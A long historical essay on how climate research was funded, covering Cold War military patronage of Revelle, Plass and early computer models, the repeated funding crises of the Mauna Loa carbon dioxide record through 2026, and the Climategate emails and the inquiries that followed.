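Asteroid hunters borrowed equipment from the US Air Force in the 1990s. Climate scientists had depended on the armed forces much more heavily in the 1950s, although few of the officers who approved their funding were interested in climate change. Before the Second World War, few institutions paid for climate research. The engineer G.S. Callendar did the period's most important research on the greenhouse effect in his spare time, according to the historian Spencer Weart in the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026). The US Weather Bureau collected a lot of data for daily forecasts, but in 1953 an advisory committee warned that its climatology was underfunded and scientifically moribund.

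The Navy decided to fund basic research in 1945, and the other services soon followed. Because of radar and the atomic bomb, some officers believed they could not predict which research would matter next, and they wanted to be on good terms with scientists before the next emergency. As the Cold War began, only physics got more military and government money than the earth sciences, according to *Cold War and Earth Sciences* (Doel, 2024). Long-range aircraft, submarines and missiles traveled through air or water, so the armed forces wanted to know how both behaved.

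### What each patron paid for

In the early 1950s most scientists thought the oceans would absorb nearly all the carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil. Roger Revelle, who ran the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, found out why they were wrong. Weart traces the funding for this work in *Roger Revelle's Discovery* (2021). Revelle had worked on sonar for the Navy during World War II, and the Office of Naval Research became Scripps's main source of project money. He used some of his funds to hire Hans Suess and Harmon Craig, who could follow carbon through the environment by measuring carbon-14, its radioactive form.

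Cosmic rays constantly make new carbon-14 in the air, and plants take it up. The carbon-14 in coal and oil decayed long ago, so burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air. Suess detected this dilution in recent wood in 1955. Using similar measurements from the sea, he and Revelle calculated that a molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air for about ten years before it dissolves in the ocean.

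That seemed to confirm that the oceans would absorb the extra carbon dioxide. But Revelle knew that seawater resists changes in its acidity. When it absorbs more carbon dioxide, chemical reactions drive most of the gas back out, so the sea takes up only about a tenth as much as a simple calculation suggests. He added this to the 1957 paper so late that the paragraph is taped onto the draft.

Revelle had returned to ocean chemistry when he led a team of scientists to the 1946 nuclear tests at Bikini atoll. In 1955 he studied an underwater nuclear test and found that the radioactive material had spread in sheets about a meter thick and 100 square kilometers in area. Water near the surface evidently mixed very slowly with the water below, so carbon dioxide would also stay near the surface. The Navy wanted to know about mixing because it might dump radioactive waste at sea, so Revelle could report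 the carbon dioxide work to the Navy as a way of measuring how fast the ocean turns over.

The Atomic Energy Commission had a more urgent reason to pay for such work. After fallout from an American test injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, the commission expanded its research into where fallout goes. It supported Ernest Anderson at Los Alamos, who worked with James Arnold of Princeton on the exchange of carbon between air and sea. Anderson justified his trips to see Revelle and Craig by citing their interest in waste disposal. The Army's ordnance office funded Arnold, though his proposal and reports did not mention weapons. Carbon-14 dating also benefited from military funding. Willard Libby, who led its development, had an Air Force contract for measuring very faint radioactivity, which was probably useful for detecting Soviet bomb tests.

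Heat-seeking missiles gave the armed forces a reason to study how infrared radiation passes through air. The physicist Gilbert Plass worked on this problem at Johns Hopkins University alongside an experimental group funded by the Office of Naval Research. He had read about a discredited theory that carbon dioxide caused the ice ages, and as a sideline he began to calculate how the gas absorbs infrared. He continued at the University of Michigan, again with Navy money, and wrote up the results in the evenings after taking a job in weapons research at Lockheed. His calculations did much to revive the greenhouse theory. The Air Force's own geophysics directorate paid for studies of weather patterns that gave early hints of how quickly the climate could change.

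The Army built Camp Century, a nuclear-powered base, under the ice in Greenland, which lies between the United States and the Soviet Union. Doel describes the base as a cover for a secret proposal to put nuclear missiles in tunnels through the ice cap. Scientists also drilled deep cores there to learn how stable the ice was, and the cores turned out to contain a record of past climates.

### How a weather model became a climate model

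The mathematician John von Neumann used early computers to simulate nuclear explosions, and saw that weather forecasting involved similar equations. From 1946 he promoted computer forecasting, and the Weather Bureau, the Navy and the Air Force gave him grants for a group at Princeton under the meteorologist Jule Charney. *A Brief History of Atmospheric General Circulation Modeling* (Edwards, 2000) recounts that von Neumann also hoped to control the weather and use it as a weapon, for example by causing a drought to ruin Soviet harvests.

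In 1950 the group made its first forecast. It covered North America with a grid of 270 points about 700 km apart, entered the weather at each point, and calculated how the air would change over three hours, then used the result as the starting point for the next three. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to produce. The results were still good enough for the Weather Bureau and the armed forces to set up a joint forecasting unit, which began issuing regular forecasts in May 1955. Human forecasters remained at least as accurate for more than a decade.

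A climate model calculates the average weather that results from fixed conditions, such as the strength of sunlight and the composition of the air. A weather forecast instead starts from today's weather and works out what happens next, and it becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes.

Suppose a tap runs into a tank at 10 liters a minute, and a drain lets out 1 liter a minute for every 2 cm of depth. An observer predicting where a ripple will be in two seconds has to know where it is now but can ignore the tap and the drain. The observer can ignore the ripples when predicting the average depth, because the water settles at 20 cm, where outflow equals inflow, whether the tank started full or empty. If a partial blockage in the drain means each liter a minute takes 2.2 cm of depth, the water settles at 22 cm. In the atmosphere, sunlight is the tap, heat escaping to space is the drain,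 and carbon dioxide is the partial blockage.

Joseph Smagorinsky, a meteorologist who built some of the first climate models, explained in an interview, Weart's *Joseph Smagorinsky* (1989), that the early forecasting models included neither sunshine nor friction. Norman Phillips, who worked in Princeton, added heating and cooling so that a model could keep running on its own. In 1955, on a computer with five kilobytes of working memory, his model produced a plausible jet stream and a realistic weather disturbance that developed over as long as a month. Phillips wanted to explain the overall pattern of the winds. According to Smagorinsky, he was not thinking about climate.

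Von Neumann used this success to press for long-term government money. The same year, the Weather Bureau created a research section under Smagorinsky, which later became the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. Smagorinsky recruited Syukuro Manabe from Tokyo in the late 1950s and gave him a large staff of programmers. By 1965 they had a nine-level model of the atmosphere. The model had to account for carbon dioxide, even at a constant concentration, because the gas affects how heat moves through the air.

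More than 20 years later, Smagorinsky recalled sitting on a mid-1960s committee that was reviewing claims about weather modification when an official from the National Science Foundation asked what anyone really knew about the effects of carbon dioxide. Smagorinsky replied that his laboratory could now do a far better calculation than before, and he asked Manabe to try. Weart, in the American Institute of Physics' essay on climate models, gives more weight to a visit from the German scientist Fritz Möller, whose simple model had produced wildly unstable temperatures. Both events could have prompted Manabe's work.

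Manabe and his colleague Richard Wetherald modeled the whole globe as a single column of air. They included convection, in which rising warm air carries heat away from the ground. When they doubled the carbon dioxide from its existing level, the model became about 2°C warmer. Their 1967 paper persuaded the geochemist Wallace Broecker that warming was something to worry about, and in a 2015 poll experts named it the most influential paper on climate change.

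Smagorinsky's group had a permanent home, published openly, and did not have to run its models fast enough for daily forecasts. In turning forecasting models into climate models, these conditions probably mattered as much as the original military grants. At the Livermore weapons laboratory, by contrast, Charles Leith had a five-level model working by 1961 but gave it up in the mid-1960s for other research. The laboratory's director, Edward Teller, had approved the model because he was interested in changing the weather. The RAND Corporation, a defense think tank, studied deliberate climate change for the Defense Department but published the results only in secret reports.

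### Civilian money and a national center

The International Geophysical Year of 1957 and 1958 involved about 60,000 scientists in 67 countries. The American organizers set aside some money for a temporary program to measure carbon dioxide, which helped Keeling start his record at Mauna Loa. The Navy built bases in Antarctica that climate scientists kept using for decades. But the Geophysical Year was a one-time effort, so it was poorly suited to funding the long measurements it started.

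The Geophysical Year affected budgets most through Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched as part of the program. The launch alarmed the United States, and Congress responded by spending more on every kind of science. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which Congress had created in 1950, had grown more than tenfold.

Some of this money went to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), which Congress established in 1960. Physicists had already put groups of universities in charge of particle accelerators that no single university could afford, and NCAR copied this arrangement. It started with 14 member universities, and the National Science Foundation funded it. In 2025, the Trump administration announced plans to break up NCAR.

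Computer modelers had helped to set up NCAR, and their work had its own budget line from the start, so their expensive calculations did not depend on renewing grants. The timing also helped, because federal money for meteorological research grew sixfold in real terms between 1958 and 1967, then barely outpaced inflation for two decades. It was much easier for a group to get a permanent place in 1960 than in 1970.

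### Did the patrons distort the research?

Weart argues that many areas of apparently pure science would have advanced far more slowly, or not at all, without Cold War money. He writes that the military had "bought an answer to a question it had never thought to ask". In an earlier article, *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming*, he called the discovery an "accidental confluence" of old interests and new techniques.

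Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, is more critical. In *Science on a Mission* (2020), her history of American oceanography, she argues that the Navy's money affected the content of the research, according to Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of the book. She accepts that the Navy paid for important discoveries, but argues that its priorities also created lasting "domains of ignorance". In 1965, for example, the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin, a Navy-funded submersible, to look for very large deep-sea animals. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* explains that sea life was a low priority for the Navy, which urgently needed to know about the seafloor and the water its submarines traveled through.

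Historians had already debated a similar question about physics. Paul Forman claimed that military money had changed the field's purpose and drawn most physicists into weapons development. Daniel Kevles replied that physics is whatever physicists do. He argued that every patron influences research, so physics had no natural course for the military to divert it from. His objection to the word "distort" is fair, but it does not answer Oreskes, who can point to particular things that nobody studied.

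Doel's work supports her account of the disciplines. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, he found that military needs raised the standing of some earth sciences and reduced opportunities in others. Biologists who studied the environment got only narrow and occasional support. Secrecy was also a problem, since the military classified ocean depth measurements. Edwards gives more support to Weart. *Nuclear weapons' surprising contribution to climate science* (2012) describes an article in which he showed that climate scientists had taken over laboratories and methods developed for tracking radioactivity and modeling nuclear blasts.

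Weart and Oreskes disagree more about what to emphasize than about the facts. Weart also describes much neglect. Military officers saw no reason to pay for research on carbon dioxide because they expected any effect to take centuries, so Plass had to write up his results in the evenings. When Revelle and his colleagues tried to work out where the carbon was going, they knew very little about how much forests and other plants absorbed. Oreskes's argument would predict this kind of gap, since the armed forces had far less use for forests than for seawater. But the gap is weak evidence for her argument, because forests may have been harder to measure.

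The Navy chose many of the questions that researchers studied, but there is little sign that it influenced their answers in the carbon dioxide work, because it had no stake in whether the oceans absorbed the gas. Its funding was therefore good for the field's credibility, though unreliable for any question the Navy did not need answered.

### When the military lost interest

Military interest in basic science began to fade after Sputnik, and during the 1960s Congress decided that the armed forces should keep their research closer to their immediate needs. The National Science Foundation took over much of the support for basic climate research. The change was gradual, and around 1970 the Defense Department's research agency was still sponsoring studies with a climate model at RAND.

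Other civilian agencies followed. In 1970 the Nixon administration combined the Weather Bureau's successor with several marine programs to form the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which took in Smagorinsky's laboratory. NASA supplied satellites, including Nimbus-3, which from 1969 measured atmospheric temperature at different heights around the world. Modelers badly needed such data to check their results. The Department of Energy, created in 1977, wanted to know whether carbon dioxide would interfere with plans to burn more coal.

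Climate research survived the change of patrons, but no agency was responsible for it. NOAA began as a merger of existing programs with no new money, and its atmospheric work concentrated on daily forecasts. In 1974 the federal government spent less than $20 million on climate research. Scientists who wanted a national program now had to argue that climate change itself deserved funding, an argument Revelle had never needed to make to the Navy. One participant blamed their slow progress on a failure to show funders any practical benefit soon enough to matter to them. When another scientist briefed an official on a 1979 report and said that problems might develop in 50 years, the official told the scientist to come back in 49.

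Congress passed the National Climate Program Act in 1978. It set up an office in NOAA with little authority and a budget of a few million dollars, while the Department of Energy won larger increases for its own carbon dioxide research. Funding stopped growing in 1980. The next year the Reagan administration planned to cut carbon dioxide research, which by then depended on the Department of Energy, whose policies the results could affect. After the New York Times ran a front-page story on a study by the NASA scientist James Hansen, which reported that the world had been getting warmer, the department withdrew funding it had promised him, and he had to lay off five people.

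## The struggle to fund the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record

The carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa started with temporary money from the International Geophysical Year, and its managers have been looking for replacement funding ever since. Charles David Keeling ran the program at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography until his death in 2005, when his son Ralph took over. *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth* (Keeling, 1998) recounts the father's four decades of this work, in which the penalties were mostly his dealings with federal program managers who wanted to cut his funding, take over his measurements, or both. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009) adds more from his files. Ralph Keeling is its second author, so both accounts give the program's side of these disputes.

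### What Keeling measured

In the mid-1950s Keeling was studying carbon in river water at the California Institute of Technology and needed to know how much carbon dioxide was in the air. Earlier chemists had published erratic values. Keeling separated the carbon dioxide from a sample of air and measured its pressure in a chamber of fixed volume with a manometer. He could then calculate the number of molecules from the gas's pressure, volume and temperature. He almost always got about 310 parts per million (ppm) in air sampled far from cities and forests.

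The manometer was too slow for continuous use, so at Mauna Loa Keeling installed an analyzer that compares the infrared light absorbed by the air with that absorbed by a reference gas of known composition. Its readings can only be as accurate as the reference gas. Carbon dioxide rose by about 0.8 ppm a year in the record's first decade, so an unnoticed drift of 0.1 ppm a year in the reference gas would have thrown the measured trend off by about an eighth.

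Keeling guarded against this with a chain of comparisons. His staff compared each cylinder of gas used in the field 20 to 30 times with a longer-lasting one. They compared that one at least 50 times with others kept at Scripps, and some of those at least 150 times with gases he had measured with the manometer. Between 1959 and 1974 they found a drift of 0.06 ppm, while carbon dioxide in the air rose by about 14 ppm. Sampling was just as careful. At the South Pole, only one person was trained to fill the flasks, and he had to hold his breath and walk ten steps into the wind before filling them.

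Keeling still missed a larger error for more than a decade. His reference gases were carbon dioxide mixed with nitrogen, and in the early 1970s his group discovered that the analyzers responded differently when oxygen was present, as it is in air. They had to raise every value in the record by 2.5 to 4 ppm. The trend hardly changed, because the error was much the same throughout. But if the group had switched to reference gases made with air without noticing the problem, the record would have shown a false jump equal to three to five years of growth. The group made new standards with air and kept the old ones to link the two sets.

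### What the record showed

Within a few years Keeling had found that carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa falls each summer as plants in the Northern Hemisphere grow and rises again as they decay, and that the yearly average was going up. By 1965 he and his colleagues had worked out that the increase was about half of what industry was emitting. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee used the result that year to project future carbon dioxide levels.

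Continuous measurement mattered because the seasonal cycle in carbon dioxide could distort the trend found by occasional surveys. Roger Revelle, who hired Keeling at Scripps, had preferred to survey many places about once a decade, while Harry Wexler of the Weather Bureau wanted a permanent station. If the yearly average rose by 8 ppm in a decade and the seasonal swing were 6 ppm, a survey in May, when the level peaks, and another ten years later in September, near the low point, would show a rise of only 2 ppm. Surveyors could avoid this by returning in the same month, but they would need to know about the cycle first.

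Other findings took decades. In 1976 Robert Bacastow, a colleague of Keeling's, showed that the rise in carbon dioxide speeds up and slows down with El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Papers in 1985 and 1996 reported that the seasonal swing in carbon dioxide was getting larger, apparently because warmer weather was changing how northern plants grow. Nobody could have proposed studying that change in 1958, and ten years of data would probably not have been enough to detect it.

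### The gap of 1964 and the first takeover attempt

The Mauna Loa carbon dioxide program shut down for a period in 1964, after Scripps Institution of Oceanography and the Mauna Loa observatory both lost staff to budget cuts ordered by Congress. The monthly record has no values for February, March or April of that year. Scripps's *Keeling Curve Lessons* reports the shutdown, although the same page says that the measurements continued "without interruption" from the late 1950s. It also says that the program would have ended in 1964 if Keeling had not pushed hard to keep it going.

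The record has other gaps. Power failures stopped the analyzer for weeks at a time in 1958. In late November 2022, lava from Mauna Loa cut the observatory's road and power line, and scientists set up instruments on neighboring Maunakea in December. NOAA, which runs the observatory, used readings from Maunakea until July 2023. Sundquist and Ralph Keeling call the record "nearly unbroken", which is a fair description.

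Success brought a different threat, that government scientists might take over Keeling's work. The 1965 panel, which included Keeling, recommended that "the U.S. Weather Bureau and its collaborators" continue precise measurements for at least several decades. Within weeks Lester Machta, a manager at the bureau, invited a Swedish specialist to help start an expanded government program. His letter cited the recommendation but left out the collaborators, meaning Keeling. The following March Machta told Keeling he hoped government scientists would relieve Keeling of the need to study the long-term trend, so that a creative scientist could work on other things.

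Sundquist and Keeling treat this as an attempt to take the work from the only people who had shown they could do it, and the Weather Bureau then had no proven program of its own. But Machta had reasonably asked, in an earlier letter, what would happen to the supply of reference gases if Keeling changed his interests or could not continue. A record meant to last for decades should not depend on one man's health and enthusiasm. Keeling happened to continue for another 40 years and to have a son qualified to succeed him, but other programs cannot rely on that.

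### Monitoring or research

In the 1970s officials at the National Science Foundation (NSF) objected that Keeling's measurements had become routine monitoring. The foundation pays for basic research, and the officials thought an operating agency should take over a measurement once scientists knew how to make it. NOAA, which had absorbed the Weather Bureau's work, began its own continuous record at Mauna Loa in May 1974. Officials at the two agencies then spent years trying to transfer all responsibility for global carbon dioxide measurements to NOAA.

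The objection makes sense as a division of labor, but it came around the time Keeling's group was discovering the nitrogen error. Finding that error took people who understood the instrument and had a scientific reason to care about 3 ppm. Keeling complained in a 1973 letter that such problems "may never be all properly solved simply because they bore people". NOAA's later work shows that a government laboratory can employ people like that too, so the danger was in handing the measurements to technicians told to repeat them and then assuming there was nothing left to discover.

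The Department of Energy eventually provided money that kept the Scripps program alive, but with odd conditions, including a "mandated convergence" with NOAA and a requirement to make two new discoveries a year, even though the record's best findings had taken 20 years to appear. According to Scripps, the most serious threat came in the early 1980s, when the NSF, NOAA and the Department of Energy were working together to put all carbon dioxide measurements under NOAA's control. By the late 1990s the agencies had stopped pressing for this, and the Scripps and NOAA programs ran side by side.

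### Half the money

The next crisis, which involved no takeover plan, began when the NSF stopped funding the carbon dioxide program. Around 2010 Ralph Keeling was receiving about $700,000 a year for it from the NSF and the Department of Energy together. After the NSF stopped paying, he cut staff and kept going on about $350,000, according to *Scientific American*'s *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*, a *Nature* report from November 2013. The report gives no reason for the NSF's decision, but it describes him moving between grant programs designed for short projects. When it was published, he was using leftover funds while he waited for an answer from the Department of Energy. "Things have never been this dire before," he said.

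He was also trying to save a record of atmospheric oxygen that he had started in 1989. Burning fuel uses up oxygen and releases carbon dioxide, while the ocean absorbs carbon dioxide without giving off a matching amount of oxygen. Comparing the two gases therefore lets scientists calculate how much carbon dioxide the ocean and plants each absorb, about a quarter of emissions in both cases. No group at NOAA was duplicating the oxygen record, and the NSF had stopped funding it in 2009.

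Scripps appealed to the public for money in July 2013 and again, on Twitter, in October. The first appeal brought in only a few small contributions. The company Earth Networks supplied a sensor at Mauna Loa. Its plan to sell data from 100 greenhouse gas stations had stalled at 25 because the climate regulation that would have created demand for the data had not come. Ralph Keeling thought private foundations would want stable government support in place before they committed. The philanthropists Eric and Wendy Schmidt later helped fund the program.

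NOAA could not easily take on the Scripps stations. Jim Butler, who ran its monitoring division, said that the two networks were valuable because they were independent, and that they would lose this independence if NOAA paid for both out of its own observations budget. His division's budget had also shrunk by 12 percent since 2011, and the division had closed ten sites. The Scripps record was therefore hard to fund, because every other funder could see that NOAA was already measuring carbon dioxide, and NOAA had a good reason not to pay for the check on its own work.

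### What kept the record going

A long record gains value when scientists keep doing the same thing, but competitive grants reward new ideas, as in the dam example. Even so, Keeling's most continuous support was a series of two- and three-year NSF grants, and Scripps says that good reviews were easier to get than steady backing from the agencies. Other scientists understood why the record mattered, but the officials above them kept changing their minds about who should be responsible for it.

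Keeling responded partly by proposing new research that needed the old measurements. His proposals to study El Niño, the seasonal swing in carbon dioxide and the exchange of carbon with the ocean offered reviewers original work to approve, and the record continued as part of the project. This worked, but he needed a new question every few years.

Even with good odds at each renewal, the program would probably have lost its funding eventually. From 1958 to 2005 it needed about 19 grants of two and a half years each. If each application had a 90 percent chance of success and a single failure would have ended the record, the chance of winning all 19 was about 14 percent. With two funders, either of which could sustain the program alone, the chance of losing both in the same round would be 1 percent, and the chance of lasting 19 rounds about 83 percent.

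That second figure holds only if the funders decide independently. When the three agencies coordinated their plans in the early 1980s, having several of them gave much less protection. Scripps therefore concludes that better coordination in Washington does not necessarily help university programs. Duplication that looks wasteful to a budget official can keep a program running. Keeling's files also list money from NASA, the National Bureau of Standards, United Nations bodies and the electric power industry's research institute.

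Keeling's persistence mattered most in 1964, when nobody else was in a position to make the measurements, but it was not always enough. He kept his continuous analyzer at Mauna Loa, but at about the same time he lost the one in Antarctica when its funding ran out despite his efforts. Flask samples continued the Antarctic record with fewer measurements.

The graph's fame is less clearly a source of funding. The rising line with its yearly zigzag helped start international research on carbon dioxide by the early 1970s, and people with no training can read it. But the public appeal failed in 2013, when the graph was already one of the best known in science. Fame probably makes it more embarrassing for an official to end the program, without making any particular official responsible for funding it.

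The second record's main value is scientific, because if one group's reference gases drift, its results will slowly separate from the other's. Keeling also wanted it as insurance, because there was "no guarantee that NOAA's program might not have problems in the future". That insurance is limited because, although Scripps and NOAA calibrate separately, both instruments sit at NOAA's observatory and rely on its road and power line. The 2022 eruption stopped both instruments, and closing the observatory would too.

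### The threats of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed eliminating all of NOAA's research laboratories, including the Global Monitoring Laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, which runs the Mauna Loa observatory. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 included no money for the agency's Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research. Freedman (2026), in *Trump wants to slash funding for federal climate and weather research*, reported that the administration had singled out the office because of its work on climate change. Earlier officials had wanted to move the carbon dioxide measurements somewhere cheaper or more suitable, but this proposal included no replacement for them.

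Congress refused, and the law that President Trump signed in January 2026 gave NOAA about $6.1 billion, roughly the same as the year before. The bill behind it set aside $634 million for the research office. The carbon dioxide record may have benefited from sharing that office's budget with tornado research in Oklahoma, which is easier to defend than a gas monitor in Hawaii. The office also funds the National Severe Storms Laboratory in Oklahoma, the home state of Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee. Cole listed the state's weather programs among the law's achievements, according to KGOU's *Federal funding law includes money for Oklahoma weather, climate institutions* (2026).

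Money that Congress appropriates still has to reach the people doing the work. Before the bill became law, a lobbyist for The Wilderness Society said it was unclear whether the administration would carry it out as written (*Congressional compromise bill rejects Trump's worst environmental cuts*, Mother Jones, 2026, first published by High Country News). On February 27 the government paused the grants that pay many of the Global Monitoring Laboratory's staff. More than half of the laboratory's scientists work for CIRES, a University of Colorado institute, rather than for NOAA. Waleed Abdalati, the director of CIRES, said NOAA had told the institute to assume no grant money would move until the government approved a spending plan.

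The money for these employees ran out on March 24. The university had covered such delays in the past because it trusted the government to pay, but Abdalati said this was now "a risk that we just can't take". KUNC's *Half of staff at Boulder’s NOAA Global Monitoring Lab face furloughs* (2026) reported that the university had told 42 people they would go on unpaid leave on May 15 unless the money arrived. Newsmax's *Trump Admin Freezes NOAA Funding; Scientists Warn of Fallout* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds NOAA, accused the White House budget director, Russell Vought, of breaking the law by holding back money Congress had approved. Both reports came out before the May deadline, so they do not show whether the university carried out the furloughs.

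The freeze casts doubt on one lesson Scripps drew from its own history, that a university can withstand policy changes better than an agency because it can draw on many sources of funding. That was true of Keeling, who had several funders. The scientists in Boulder also work at a university, but a single agency paid their salaries through grants, and officials could stop those grants without closing a laboratory or dismissing a civil servant. A monitoring program can lose half its staff if the payments stop, even when it has a statute, a budget line and an appropriation.

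For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to cut NOAA's budget to $4.5 billion and, again, to eliminate its research office. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, released in November 2026, rejects both requests and keeps NOAA's funding flat or raises it slightly, as Gerard (2026) explains in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*. The bill is not yet law, and NOAA, like NASA, is running on the continuing resolution that expires on December 11.

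Ralph Keeling has been looking for support outside the yearly budget. He formed the Keeling Curve Foundation with scientists from several fields to persuade governments, companies and philanthropists to pay for long environmental records in general. Revkin, who has advised the foundation, presented its case in *A Vital Challenge* in May 2026. One of Keeling's examples was CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer and that governments had agreed to phase out. Measurements from monitoring stations showed that its decline had slowed, which led investigators to illegal production in China. Nobody would have caught the illegal production if the measurements had stopped when the treaty seemed to be working.

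The foundation faces the difficulty Ralph Keeling described in 2013, when he expected donors to wait for evidence of steady government support. That evidence is weaker now. Betsy Weatherhead, an Earth observation specialist who joined him in the May discussion, said that commitments to monitoring were already reviving, with much of the revival outside the United States. Lavelle reports in *Global Scientists Anticipate Less Reliance on the US in Future Carbon Monitoring* that scientists abroad also expect to rely less on American carbon measurements. Their stations could follow the global trend if Mauna Loa closed, but none could extend the record that began there in 1958.

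## Climategate and the credibility of climate science

By 2009, the global temperature record, like the carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa, had independent checks. These checks helped settle whether scientists at the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) of the University of East Anglia in England had faked the warming, but not whether the scientists had hidden information from people they distrusted.

CRU had only about 16 staff, most of them students and researchers without permanent posts. It maintained one of the three main records of land temperature since 1850 and used tree rings to estimate earlier temperatures. On November 17, 2009, someone anonymously posted more than 1,000 emails and 3,000 other documents from a CRU server through a climate-skeptic blog. Newspapers began covering the story on November 20, 17 days before the United Nations climate summit opened in Copenhagen. The police later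 blamed a sophisticated outside attack, but closed the case in 2012 without identifying anyone.

### The most quoted emails

In November 1999 Phil Jones, later CRU's director, was preparing a graph of the past thousand years' temperatures for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) report. He told colleagues that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" of adding thermometer readings to each series, starting from 1961 in one of them "to hide the decline". Mike was Michael Mann, an American climate scientist who had published a similar temperature reconstruction in *Nature*.

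The decline was in a tree-ring series that Jones's colleague Keith Briffa had compiled. Many people took it to be a fall in the world's temperature, which was rising. To estimate past temperatures, scientists compare tree rings with thermometer readings from the same years, then apply the relationship to older wood. In some northern forests the rings tracked temperature until about 1960, after which they implied cooling while thermometers showed warming. Nobody fully understands why. Jones cut the series off at about 1960 and continued the line with thermometer data.

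Lord Lawson, a former British finance minister who chaired the skeptical Global Warming Policy Foundation, accepted that "trick" meant a clever method but objected to hiding the mismatch between tree rings and thermometers after 1960. If tree rings failed to register recent warmth, they might also have failed to register warmth in the Middle Ages, and the graph would make medieval times look too cool. Readers needed to see the mismatch to judge the rest of the line.

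According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010), the phrase was shorthand for discarding data known to be wrong, and CRU had discussed the mismatch openly in scientific papers. This answers the charge of a cover-up well, but a reader of the WMO graph would not have known to consult those papers. The university's own inquiry, led by the former civil servant Sir Muir Russell, was stricter. Its report, *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010), did not object to cutting a series short or joining two kinds of data, but called the graph misleading because neither the caption nor the text explained what Jones had done.

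The Muir Russell panel also called the graph on the WMO cover iconic. In *The Muir Russell report*, a post on the blog RealClimate, Gavin and Mike (2010) objected that hardly anyone had heard of the graph before the emails came out. Mike was Mann, who had a stake in the matter, but their point is fair. A similar graph in the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a larger concern because many more people read that report.

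In July 2004 Jones wrote to Mann about two papers he wanted to keep out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". Jones later said he was only commenting on their quality. The IPCC cited both papers in its 2007 report, and Russell and colleagues found that Jones could not have decided the text alone, because he belonged to a large team of authors. The email shows a bad attitude, but Jones doesn't seem to have acted on it.

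A request from May 2008 is harder to excuse. Jones asked Mann to delete any emails with Briffa about the 2007 IPCC report, and said that Briffa would do the same. Earlier that month, Jones had told Mann and others that someone was requesting that correspondence under the UK's Freedom of Information Act.

These emails led to two separate charges, that CRU had fraudulently manipulated data to invent or exaggerate global warming, and that it had withheld data and correspondence from people entitled to them. Opponents often treated the charge of secrecy as proof of fraud, and some defenders answered it by pointing out that the charge of fraud had failed.

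### What the inquiries found

At least seven official bodies looked into the affair:

| Inquiry | What it examined | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons committee, March 2010 | CRU's openness and honesty, and the university's plans for its own inquiries | No sign of dishonesty; a culture of withholding information |
| Oxburgh panel, set up by the university, April 2010 | Eleven CRU papers | No deliberate malpractice; too little help from statisticians |
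| Russell review, set up by the university, July 2010 | The scientists' conduct | Honesty and rigor not in doubt; a consistent lack of openness; one misleading graph |
| Penn State, February and July 2010 | Mann, who worked there | No misconduct; criticism for sharing unpublished papers without clear permission |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), July 2010 | Petitions to reconsider its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public | No reason to change the finding |
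| Inspector general of the US Commerce Department, February 2011 | NOAA's part in the emails | No manipulation of temperature data; inadequate searches for some requested records |
| Inspector general of the US National Science Foundation, August 2011 | Mann's research | No evidence of misconduct |

The strongest evidence against fraud came from a test that anyone could repeat. Russell's team downloaded temperature readings from two public archives in the United States and wrote its own program to average them, which took less than two days. The program calculated how far each station's temperature departed from its normal level, then averaged these departures within each square of a global grid and finally over the whole globe. The resulting warming curve was nearly the same as CRU's. It hardly changed when the team switched between raw readings and readings that other scientists had adjusted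 for changes such as a station moving. CRU itself had adjusted only about a tenth of its stations. To fake the trend, Jones would have needed help from several other organizations. *The Independent Climate Change Email Review* (University of East Anglia, 2010) records that the team published its code that October.

CRU did much worse on openness. Critics had asked since 2002 for a list of the stations behind its temperature record. Most of the readings were public, but without the list nobody could reproduce CRU's result exactly. CRU and the university released the list of 4,138 stations only in October 2007, after a formal request, a refusal and an appeal. Russell and colleagues called CRU's responses "unhelpful and defensive" and said that it should have published the list with its results.

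Jones faced hostile requests. The university logged only seven formal requests between January 2007 and June 2009, then about 60 in five days that July, most of them seeking confidentiality agreements with foreign weather services. One was a form letter that still contained the instruction "insert 5 or so countries". Lawson told the House of Commons committee that the July requests were a reaction to earlier refusals, and the dates support his account. In February 2005, a month after the right to request information took effect, Jones had written that he would rather delete the station file than hand it over.

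The university shares the blame. It had a trained official for such requests, but CRU did not send one through him until 2007. According to an email Jones wrote the next year, university staff became very supportive once he had shown them what kind of people were asking. CRU had the university's lawyers and administrators behind it, but they sided with the scientists when they should have been explaining the law to them.

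### Objections to the inquiries

The main critic of the three British inquiries was Andrew Montford, who had written a book attacking Mann's reconstruction. In *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for Lawson's foundation, he argued that they were hurried, had unclear terms of reference and were not independent enough of the people under investigation. His complaint about speed had some merit, since the House of Commons committee held a single day of hearings before a general election.

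The Russell review started badly when one member, the editor of *Nature*, resigned on the day of its launch because he had already defended the CRU scientists in an interview. Another member, Geoffrey Boulton, had worked at the University of East Anglia until 1986. Russell replied that anyone with the right expertise would have an opinion on climate change. His team interviewed CRU and university staff but not their main critics, and held no public hearings, although the House of Commons committee had asked for them where possible. The team argued that it was making no findings about the critics and that its conclusions rested on facts others could check.

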